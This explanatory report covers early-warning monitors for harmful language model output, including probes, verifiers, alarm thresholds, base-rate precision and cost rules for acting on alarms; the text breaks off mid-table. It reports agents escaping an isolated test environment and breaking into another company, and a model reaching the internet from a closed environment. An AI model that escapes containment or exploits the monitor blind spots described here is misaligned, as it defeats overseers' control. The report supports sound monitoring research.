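# Early warnings of harmful language model outputs, and how reliable they must be before anyone acts on them

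## What counts as an early warning, and the arithmetic of acting on one

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an early-warning signal is a measurement that predicts the model will produce output its developer does not want. That output can range from an invented drug dose to a command that wipes a customer's files. Developers train models to avoid such output, but Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that models still produce unsafe output after that training. Developers therefore also test models before release and monitor them in use. A warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on and is right often enough to make acting worthwhile.

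### Three monitoring tasks

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve an algebra problem. The chatbot writes a page of sound working, then repeats "now check the case x = 2" until it reaches the maximum response length. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses repetition loops like this to distinguish three jobs that a monitor can do.

A monitor can classify the whole response once it is finished. It can also detect the loop after it has started, which spares the student the remaining pages. Or it can warn before the loop starts, when the text still looks like normal algebra and there is still time to prevent the failure entirely.

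A monitor computes a number, called its signal, and raises an alarm when the signal crosses a preset threshold. The onset is the first token or action that belongs to the failure. An alarm before the onset is an early warning, and its lead time is the interval from the alarm to the onset, or to the harm that follows. An alarm after the onset is a detection, however quickly it comes. Someone has to decide where the onset lies, and the decision affects the result. De Negri and colleagues put it at the first token of the first loop, before any reader could notice a repetition. A later onset would have made every alarm look earlier.

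### One response, a running system, an unreleased model

The student's loop involves one response and takes only seconds. When a monitor warns of it, software can discard the draft and have the model write another (resampling), block the response, or let it through and log the case for later study.

Warnings can also concern a running system, such as a chatbot service with many users or an agent, meaning a language model that works on a task for hours by running commands and using tools. The usual response is to call a person, who may then pause the system. It is harder to say when the harm begins in these cases. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their isolated environment and later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then ran the recorded behaviour through an improved set of monitors. According to The Tribune's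 *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. The alarm would therefore have detected the escape after it happened and given early warning of the breach. These timings come from OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent validation, according to Diario TI's report *OpenAI* (2026).

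Developers also want warnings about models that nobody outside the company can use yet. The signal then comes from test results, the harm may be months away, and the developer can withhold, delay or restrict access to the model. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), written for Google DeepMind, uses "early warning" in this sense. Developers would test a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or deceiving people, and for its tendency to use them harmfully. The results would inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, what to report, and how tightly to secure it. Shevlane acknowledged that tests would miss some risks because those risks depend more on the society around the model than on the model itself.

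### Where the signals come from

The cheapest signal comes from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, the activations, and uses them to work out what comes next. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

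$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant; engineers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples of acceptable and unwanted text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, leaving only the probe's own sums. Their probes score the user's request before the model writes anything.

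A verifier is a separate model that reads the text and scores it for safety or correctness. Schirmer and colleagues used one that grades each step of a mathematical solution and another, Llama Guard, that estimates the probability that a conversation is safe. A verifier has to process all the text itself, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of the service.

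Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read that too. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system in which one OpenAI model read the reasoning and tool use of the company's coding agents and passed suspicious cases to people. The model reviewed each session after it had ended. Written reasoning can support an earlier warning only if the agent writes down its plan and the monitor reads it before the agent acts.

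User reactions, such as complaints, low ratings or a customer asking the same question a third time, come too late to protect the person who reacts. But a sudden rise in them can warn the operator before the same fault affects more users.

### Thresholds and error rates

Someone must choose a threshold before any of these scores can lead to action. If a higher score means more danger, a lower threshold catches more unwanted cases but also flags more acceptable ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that raise an alarm. The missed-detection rate is the share of unwanted cases that raise none, and the detection rate is 100% minus the missed-detection rate.

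Investigating alerts reveals false alarms but not missed detections, so a developer also has to inspect some of the traffic that its monitor has passed as harmless. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of this traffic for a further check.

Research papers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted case scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how early the monitor fires. De Negri and colleagues included a rule that flags a response only at the last permitted token. Looping responses run to the maximum length and healthy ones rarely do, so the rule reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the model Apertus. It can't serve as a warning, because the loop has already used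 up the whole response by the time the rule fires.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can also be the worse choice at the threshold people would use in practice. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared monitors built on two large language models, Astra and Gemini, with a filter that computes its score from a short formula. The test covered 4,200 decisions, 503 of them violations. The language-model monitors had the higher AUROC, 0.96 against 0.90. But the people who answer alarms are affected by precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and the filter's precision was 98%, against 72% for Astra and 74% for Gemini.

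To choose a threshold, developers set aside a calibration set of labelled cases that they don't use to train the monitor or in its final test. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, they choose the threshold that only 1% of the acceptable calibration cases cross. The rate then holds in use if calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally defines a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order, which here means that calibration cases and later traffic are statistically indistinguishable. Suppose there are 99 acceptable calibration cases and one new acceptable case. If the hundred are exchangeable, the new one is no likelier than any other to have the highest score, so a threshold set at the highest calibration score produces a false alarm on it with a probability of at most 1 in 100. *Conformal Prediction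 for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that exchangeability is a weaker condition than the textbook assumption of independent draws from one distribution.

This condition is still hard to meet. Attackers reword their requests when a filter stops them, developers swap in a new model, and customers start pasting in whole reports. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. The question of transport is whether an error rate measured on the calibration set still holds in deployment, and the arithmetic below assumes that it does.

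### Why most alarms about rare harm are false

If a service produces 1,000,000 responses and 100 are harmful, the base rate (the share of harmful cases among all those monitored) is 1 in 10,000. A monitor that detects 95% of the harmful responses and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the acceptable ones would flag 95 harmful responses and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable ones. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 would be correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

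With $\pi$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Keeping detection at 95% and varying the other two quantities gives this:

| Base rate of harm | Precision at 1% false alarms | Precision at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 90.5% |
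| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.99% |

The bottom row describes a test set with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable cases. On this set, 99% of the monitor's alarms are correct, whereas 99% are wrong in the service above. AUROC does not reflect this difference. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration by Saito and Rehmsmeier that precision changes with the base rate, while AUROC and similar measures do not. In the service, catching all 100 harmful responses would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, but cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 100 would raise it to nearly 50%.

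Psychologists use the term "base-rate fallacy" for judging how likely something is without considering how rare it is in general. Computer security researchers encountered the problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them traces of a break-in. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to flag only 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

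Whether a monitor is good enough therefore depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions that a model has not yet carried out, calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of these actions and at least 70% of its alarms are correct, at a base rate of 8%. The 8% is a measured rate of malicious requests from users, which the paper describes as only a proxy for misbehaviour by models. By the formula, a monitor that just meets both thresholds has a false-alarm rate of about 2.8%. If the same monitor were used where harm occurs once in 10,000 cases, fewer than 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

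The formula also assumes that $d$ and $f$ stay the same when harm becomes rarer. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can spot wrong calculations in medical physics, states this assumption. It measured its rates on a set of items, half of which contained a planted and mostly large error, then projected them to a setting where 1% of calculations are wrong. Errors that people make by accident may be smaller and harder to see than planted ones. Establishing a very low false-alarm rate also takes many test cases. A developer would have to run about 30,000 independent acceptable cases without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%.

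A rate means little without its alarm unit, the unit for which alarms and their consequences are counted: a token, a response, a task or a conversation. As a reference point, De Negri and colleagues calculated that randomly flagging roughly one token in 10,000 was enough to disturb 5% of healthy responses, because each response contains hundreds of tokens that could be flagged. False alarms accumulate in the same way when a monitor checks an agent repeatedly.

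### When an alarm justifies an action

A precision of 0.9% can still be good enough. It depends on what the operator does with the alarm.

Let $p$ be the probability of harm given the alarm. If the operator knows only that the alarm went off, $p$ is simply the precision. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of acting on a case that was acceptable, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the extra cost of leaving a harmful case alone when one could have acted. Acting then costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ on average, and doing nothing costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is the better choice when

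$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The standard source for the rule in machine learning is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) restates it in this form. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different baselines, which is why $C_{\text{miss}}$ above is the difference between acting and not acting rather than the whole damage.

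Medicine reached the same idea earlier, in a model by Pauker and Kassirer that *The threshold model revisited* describes. In that model, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. This threshold can be low or high. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. A person's threshold also shows how they weigh the two errors. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. With a threshold of 5%, the ratio would be 19, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical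 utility of diagnostic tests*.

For the service with 100 harmful responses in a million, assume that each one that gets through does 1,000 dollars of damage. Resampling a response needlessly costs perhaps one cent, so resampling is worthwhile at any probability of harm above 0.001%. A human check, which costs 5 dollars when needless, is worthwhile above 0.5%. Suspending a customer's account, which costs 500 dollars when wrong, is worthwhile only above 33%. When the monitor raises an alarm, the probability of harm is 0.94%, which is high enough for resampling or a human check but far too low for a suspension. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the probability would be 48.7%, high enough even for a suspension. $C_{\text{false}}$ is lower for actions that are easier to reverse. A needless resample can be corrected almost at once with another draft, whereas a wrongly suspended customer may go elsewhere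 before the account is restored.

A late alarm has to be more reliable than an early one, because acting on it prevents less damage, which lowers $C_{\text{miss}}$. If the alarm comes when half the damage is done, acting can save only the other 500 dollars, and the threshold for the human check rises from 0.5% to 0.99%. The same alarm, still at 0.94%, no longer justifies the check.

Acting on a warning may itself do harm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied an intervention that inserts a marker of low confidence into a model's reasoning whenever an outside monitor flags a step. The marker can prompt the model to correct a wrong step, but it can also derail the solution if the step was right. The monitor's break-even precision is the accuracy lost on sound steps divided by the sum of that loss and the accuracy gained on faulty steps.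 This has the same form as Elkan's threshold, with accuracy in place of money. The break-even precision varied considerably between models, so a monitor precise enough for one may do net damage on another.

Some monitors attach a score to each case, but the score may need correcting before it can serve as $p$ in the rule. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and acceptable examples might return 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Elkan shows how to correct this score for a different base rate, provided that harmful and acceptable cases each still resemble those in training. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds fall to 9 to 9,999 and the probability to 0.09%. The correction also assumes that the original score was a calibrated probability. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) cautions that fixed cost thresholds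 no longer guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident.

The rule applies to one alarm at a time, so it doesn't account for the limited time people have to check alarms. At five minutes each, 10,094 human checks take 841 hours. Axelsson believed that with low precision, a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even if there was time to investigate them all. A false alarm therefore wastes time and also makes people less likely to react to the next one.

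Operators partly avoid this problem by gathering evidence with a less demanding step before taking a more demanding one. Harm is already 94 times as common among the 10,094 flagged responses as in all traffic. A second check with the same error rates, whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would keep about 90 of the 95 harmful responses and only 100 of the 9,999 acceptable ones, for a precision of 47%. Real checks tend to make mistakes on the same confusing cases, so the true gain is smaller. OpenAI's monitoring, as NDTV Profit describes it, follows this pattern. Probes that are allowed to raise false alarms run first, then a language model reviews what they flag, and then an agent investigates. In September 2026 an OpenAI model found a way onto the internet from an environment meant to be closed. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person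 began to review it three minutes later. The most disruptive step, an 11-day pause in training the company's most advanced models, came after that review had begun.

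## Predicting a bad response before the model writes it

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first token. Its activations at that point reflect the request and, to some degree, the response it is about to give. A probe that reads these activations can give the earliest possible warning about a single response, because the model hasn't written any of it yet.

### How the probe makes its forecast

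Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes of this kind, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One of their example questions asks whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit bone or resorb it. The model writes two sentences of explanation and then answers "B", and the probe has to predict that answer before the model writes any of this.

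To build the probe, Ashok and May ran the model on many such questions. For each one, they stored the model's answer and the activations at the prompt's last token, taken from the 18th of 32 layers. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict the answer from the activations. A program can check the finished text for its answer or format, so nobody had to label the responses by hand. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough. Probes that read tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing, and accuracy jumped near the end of the prompt.

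On many prompts the activations don't settle what the model will do, so Ashok and May let the probe abstain. The probe gives each possible behaviour a probability and makes a forecast only if the highest probability reaches a threshold $q$. They chose $q$ on a calibration set, as the lowest value that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{number of correct forecasts with top probability} \ge q}{\text{number of all forecasts with top probability} \ge q} \ge 0.9$$

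Suppose that the probe's top probability is at least 0.8 on 400 of 1,000 calibration cases, and that its forecast is correct on 360 of those, or 90%. If no lower threshold reaches 90%, $q$ is 0.8 and the probe will make a forecast on roughly 40% of later cases. On the rest it makes no forecast and the model answers as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the probe never makes a forecast.

### What the guarantee covers

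The idea comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible answers with a known error rate. For each of $n$ calibration cases, one computes a score: one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer. The cut-off is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha$ at 10%, that is the 90th smallest. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the cut-off. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, then

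$$P(\text{the set contains the true answer}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This bound averages over all cases and counts an empty set as a miss, so a system with 90% coverage can return an empty set on at most 10% of cases. Ashok and May's probe gave no forecast on nearly 85% of cases in one dataset, so the bound can't explain why its forecasts are usually right. The threshold rule in their February 2025 preprint applies instead to accuracy among cases that receive a forecast, and it ensures that accuracy only on the calibration set. Because the rule picks the lowest threshold that passes, with no margin for chance variation, accuracy on new cases can fall below 90%.

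Even a strict bound on the probe's accuracy would not limit the share of its alarms that are false. Suppose the probe makes 100 forecasts, and it correctly predicts acceptable behaviour in 95 and wrongly raises an alarm in the other five. Its accuracy is 95%, but its precision is zero because every alarm is false. A related method, conformal risk control, can instead bound a chosen error, such as missed detections.

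### What the probe could forecast

The share of cases with a forecast varied widely between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Dataset | Cases with a forecast | Accuracy of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining an unanswerable question | KnownUnknown | just over 15% | over 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request | WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
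| Breaking a required JSON format | three question sets | over 8% on two, none on the third | at least 84% |

The probes could forecast whether the model would be unsure of its answer in only about 4% of cases. Ashok and May found similar results on a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model, and within the Llama family the probes did better on larger models. They did worse on longer responses. Their accuracy was close to chance when predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, a behaviour that many developers would most like to predict. Ashok and May suspect that a linear probe can only use knowledge that the model's activations already encode, and that this knowledge is missing when the model can't identify the right answer.

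The largest safety claim is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that an early-warning system built on the probes cut jailbreaks by 91%, from 30% to 2.7%, compared with a model that already had instructions to refuse malicious requests. A system that refused every request would cut jailbreaks by 100%, so judging the reduction also requires knowing how many harmless requests the system refuses.

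### Forecasting after one token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reads a model's activations after the model has written a single token. The researchers trained the system to predict the harmfulness of the finished response. Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered prompts from five safety benchmarks in full. Three larger language models judged every response, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the borderline cases that would be hardest for a monitor in use.

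ForeSight fits a linear classifier at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keeps the activations with the largest weights. It then groups activations that rise and fall together, averages each group, and gives more weight to the layers that performed best on validation data. A small neural network turns the result into a probability of harm and raises an alarm at 0.5.

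Wang and colleagues compared this with safety classifiers and general language models that saw the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response. They also trained a text classifier on the same ten tokens and three rival methods on early output probabilities or activations. ForeSight had the best F1 score in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. F1 combines precision with the detection rate, and ForeSight's published values fit an average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones. Such an average hides how many alarms were false and how many were missing, but one can work backwards. For Qwen3-8B, the following counts reproduce ForeSight's published accuracy and F1:

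| Benchmark | Responses | Harmful | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S-Eval | 177 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| CatQA | 103 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| ToxicChat | 94 | 18 | 13 | 6 |
| WildJailbreak | 109 | 21 | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 577 | 59 | 33 | 20 |

If these counts are right, ForeSight missed 44% of the harmful responses and raised a false alarm on 3.9% of the harmless ones. About 62% of its alarms were correct, with 10% of all responses being harmful. Llama 3.1 8B wrote harmful responses far more often. ForeSight's scores for that model on HarmEval are consistent with catching 27 of 34 harmful responses and raising false alarms on 11 of 52 harmless ones (21%).

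On HarmEval with Qwen3-8B, ForeSight's published F1 is 26.5 points higher than its best competitor's, but that lead depends on one harmful response. Latent Guard, another probe, seems to have caught the same response with two false alarms instead of one. Its published F1 of 50 is consistent with scoring only the harmful responses. Averaging the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses would raise it to about 74, compared with 83 for ForeSight.

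ForeSight performed even worse on benchmarks it was not trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, the average F1 was between 42 and 59 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 59 and 72 for Qwen3-8B. On most of these benchmarks, labeling every response harmless gives an F1 between 38 and 50.

### Dangerous prompts and dangerous responses

A dangerous prompt can get a harmless response, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. A probe that only recognises dangerous prompts can still appear to predict responses. Ashok and May's preprint used a mix of malicious and harmless requests, with the model instructed to refuse the malicious ones. If half the requests were malicious, and the model refused 70% of these and none of the others, a probe that predicted refusal for every malicious prompt would be right 85% of the time without any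 information about the response. Flagging every malicious prompt would also stop every jailbreak, so a 91% reduction in jailbreaks doesn't show that a probe predicts the model's response.

One way to separate the two explanations is to run the model on harmful prompts alone and check whether the probe scores the ones that succeed above the ones that fail. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, wrapping 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in the kind of text that jailbreakers use. The wrapping raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled from 5% to 27%. A probe trained to recognise harmful prompts still separated the wrapped harmful requests from the wrapped harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.80. But among the harmful requests alone, its AUROC for success was 0.22, meaning it tended to score the 27 attacks that worked below the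 73 that failed.

A plausible reason is that the model refuses requests it detects as harmful, so the attacks that succeed are those the probe also scores as harmless. Luo and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. Across nine combinations of three models' probes and three models' responses, the reversal was clear in six, with an AUROC below 0.5. In the other three, the AUROC was not clearly above or below 0.5.

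They then trained a new probe on the same kind of activations, using the outcome as the label. Its AUROC among the wrapped harmful prompts was 0.93. So the activations contain information about the response before the first token, and a probe can detect it if its training labels describe responses. With a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, the harmfulness probe admitted 65 of the 100 attacks, and 23 of those succeeded. When the outcome-trained probe admitted the same number, about 4 succeeded.

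These figures come from 27 successful attacks on one model, as scored by automated judges. A different judge counted only 14. On WildJailbreak the outcome-trained probe's AUROC fell to 0.73, not far above the 0.65 of a simple classifier that weights the prompt's words.

ForeSight partly controls for the harmfulness of the question. Its labels describe responses, and HarmEval and CatQA are collections of harmful questions, so recognizing that a question is harmful would not help predict the response. On Llama 3.1 8B, its predictions were correct for 79% of HarmEval and 65% of CatQA. They could still depend on the topic or severity of the question.

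The evidence in *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) is harder to interpret. They fitted a logistic regression, the simple probe from the previous section, to the activations at the prompt's last token in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it reached an AUROC above 0.9. They describe its output as the probability that a prompt will elicit a harmful response, but they call what it detects "harmful intent", and a high AUROC across harmful and harmless examples could reflect either. Activations from early layers worked about as well as those from the last ones, whereas early layers did poorly in Ashok and May's tests of actual behaviour. This contrast suggests that the probe in *Learning to Stay Safe* mostly detects the wording or topic of the prompt, which the model can represent with little processing.

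In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy and found that the distinguishing features persist even when the model complies. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes trained to detect harmful prompts perform poorly on unfamiliar data because they learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

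### One prompt, many responses

Even the best possible probe can't always predict whether a response will be harmful, because chatbots usually pick each token at random, according to probabilities that the model computes. The same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful response the next, even though the activations at the end of the prompt, and therefore the probe's score, are the same both times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates a prompt's chance of producing unwanted output by sampling many responses to it. Even prompts that look safe can have a small chance of a harmful response.

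Let $r(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ leads to a harmful response. A probe that uses only the prompt can at best estimate $r(x)$. If $r(x)$ is 0.3, an alarm will be false seven times out of ten, and without an alarm a harmful response will be missed three times out of ten. Suppose $r(x)$ is 0.1 for half of all prompts and 0.5 for the other half. A probe that estimates $r(x)$ exactly would reach an AUROC of only 0.74, because many harmful and harmless responses would have the same score.

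The limit matters most for borderline requests. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil asked four large models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a new conversation. The predictions were good overall but much weaker near the boundary between what a model accepts and what it refuses. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token. Luo and colleagues did this in their main test, and the reversed ranking remained when they also drew five random responses per prompt. If the developer keeps the randomness, the monitor has to wait for more of the response, since each token the model writes settles part of what was random before. ForeSight uses one token of the response, and monitors that keep reading as the model writes use more.

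### What an alarm on the prompt can justify

Resampling, the easiest remedy in the previous section, can't clear this kind of alarm, because a new draft starts from the same prompt and receives the same score. The operator has to change something other than the draft.

One option is to hold back a flagged response, once finished, until a verifier has checked it. A false alarm then uses some extra computing and makes the user wait. With ForeSight's error rates on Qwen3-8B, the verifier would check about 4% of harmless responses instead of all of them, but 44% of harmful ones would go unchecked. An operator who can check every response therefore shouldn't use the probe to choose which ones to skip.

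Rerouting can inconvenience the user somewhat more than closer checks do. The system can pass the request to a more careful model or add stricter instructions, so a user with a harmless request may get a slower or more guarded answer. The inconvenience is trivial for a predicted format error, because the system only has to repeat the format instructions. The evidence supports both closer checks and rerouting, provided the developer has measured the error rates on its own traffic.

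If one response in 1,000 would be harmful, refusing requests based on ForeSight's predictions would deny answers to about 69 harmless requests for each harmful response prevented. That may be acceptable to prevent help with a weapon, but hardly to prevent an insulting joke. The harmfulness probe that Luo and colleagues tested did worse, blocking 5.7% of harmless prompts but only 4 of the 27 successful attacks.

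Goel and colleagues use a risk score, from their probe or from a judge model, to decide how strongly to hold a model to its original behaviour while it learns from new data. A false alarm makes the model learn a little less from a harmless example, but doesn't directly harm users. After models were trained on harmful data, attacks succeeded about 97% of the time without protection and 2% to 9% of the time with this method. With an existing defence that doesn't use a risk score, they succeeded 4% to 14% of the time, so most of the protection did not depend on the score.

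## Warning before a failure begins inside a response

A monitor that runs while the model generates a response can use information that did not exist when the prompt ended. It also makes a new decision at every token, so it has many more chances to raise a false alarm. The repetition loops from the algebra example are a good test of whether such a monitor can warn of a failure before it starts or only detect it. De Negri and colleagues trained probes to predict these loops and designed a protocol, PREWARN, to measure when the probes raise alarms.

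### Scoring an alarm against the onset

The protocol starts from responses in which someone has marked the onset. The evaluator then fixes the monitor's threshold on validation data, which act as the calibration set, before running it on the test responses. For loops, De Negri and colleagues chose a false-alarm budget $\beta$, the largest share of healthy responses that may raise an alarm, and took the lowest threshold that stays within it:

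$$\tau(\beta) = \min\left\{t : \frac{\text{healthy responses with any token score} \ge t}{\text{all healthy responses}} \le \beta\right\}$$

One token scoring at or above the threshold counts as an alarm for the whole response. Missing harmful text can do more harm than a false alarm, so an evaluator could set a fixed missed-detection rate instead.

The evaluator then runs the monitor on the test responses and compares the first alarm in each with the onset of the failure. The early-warning rate is the share of flagged failures whose first alarm comes before the onset. If a monitor flags 100 loops and 60 of the first alarms come before the loop begins, the rate is 60%. The rate leaves out loops that the monitor never flags, so a monitor that flagged only one loop in 100, but flagged it early, would score 100%. Evaluators therefore need to report the detection rate as well.

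The median lead is the median distance from the first alarm to the onset across all flagged failures, counting late alarms as negative. Warning coverage is the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags. A monitor can raise its warning coverage by flagging more tokens everywhere, so PREWARN also reports how much of the earlier text the monitor flags.

Some alarms come before a loop starts by chance, because every loop has ordinary text before it. The protocol therefore includes a random monitor, which flags each token with a small fixed probability, chosen to give it the same false-alarm budget as the probe. A probe has learned something about the coming loop only if its early-warning rate is higher than the random monitor's.

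### How early the probes fired

Three open models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered 3,630 prompts ten times each, with up to 4,096 tokens per response. The prompts came from seven sources and covered mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that reached that limit and quoted the words where a loop began.

Four reviewers then checked these verdicts by hand in the test data. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, depending on the model, but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of the confirmed ones. On Apertus, Claude had placed ten onsets 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so alarms raised after those loops began would have looked like early warnings. The results below use the reviewers' labels. Only one reviewer read each response, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed.

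The main probe is "frozen": its training leaves the language model unchanged. De Negri and colleagues trained it to give a high score starting 256 tokens before the onset, while the text still looks normal. The table shows its early-warning rate and the median position of its first alarm, in tokens before or after the onset, for three false-alarm budgets. The test responses contained 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral.

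| Model | Random monitor, 5% budget | Probe, 1% budget | Probe, 5% budget | Probe, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 25% | 43%, 38 late | 66%, 172 early | 75%, 253 early |
| Llama | 34% | 18%, 250 late | 59%, 137 early | 72%, 368 early |
| Mistral | 17% | 8%, 300 late | 26%, 108 late | 38%, 57 late |

At the 5% budget, the probe flagged at least 99% of the loops in every model. Most of those alarms were warnings on Apertus and Llama, but detections on Mistral. The probe flagged no more of the last 256 tokens before a Mistral loop than of the text before that. Mistral may give little sign of a loop before it starts, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

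The false-alarm budget mattered as much as the model. On Apertus and Llama, the probe flagged more tokens as the loop approached, so a stricter threshold delayed the first alarm. With a 1% budget, the median alarm came after the loop had begun on all three models. A developer who needs few false alarms may therefore have to settle for detecting loops instead of predicting them.

Simple formulas that need no training gave little early warning. Measures of how often recent words repeat had early-warning rates of at most 30% on Apertus at the 5% budget, close to the random monitor's 25%. They mostly respond to repetition that has already happened, so they tend to fire after the loop's first cycle.

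### Whether to discard the draft

On Apertus, about 32 of every 1,000 test responses loop. At the 5% budget, the frozen probe flags all 32, 21 of them before the loop begins. It also flags about 54 of the 968 healthy responses. When the alarm goes off before any loop has begun, the probability that one will follow is therefore 21 in 75, or 28%. At the 1% budget, that probability is about 50%, but the probe warns of only 13 of the 32 loops.

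A 28% probability of a loop can be enough to justify resampling. Half of the loops on Apertus begin by about token 820, so suppose the alarm comes at token 650. Discarding a draft that wouldn't have looped wastes 650 tokens, while discarding one that is about to loop saves the remaining 3,446. Resampling therefore saves tokens on average when the probability of a loop is above 650/(650 + 3,446), or 16%. This threshold assumes that the new draft won't loop, and it counts only computing, although the user may already have read half of the discarded draft. De Negri and colleagues did not test resampling or any other intervention.

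They did test an "adapted" probe, for which they also trained small additions to the model's layers below the probe. It needs more computation because the original model has to keep writing unchanged, so the adapted layers must process the text a second time. On Apertus, adaptation at the same layer raised warning coverage from 19% to 52%, but the early-warning rate only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags fell long before the loop, in responses that the frozen probe had already flagged, so they add little for an operator who acts on the first alarm.

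### Why AUROC leaves out timing

To compute AUROC for whole responses, an evaluator usually gives each response the highest score of any of its tokens. Where that token lies makes no difference. Imagine three monitors, each of which gives every healthy response a highest score of 0.2 and every looping response a highest score of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, they behave as follows on a response whose loop begins at token 800:

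| Monitor | First alarm | Position relative to the onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
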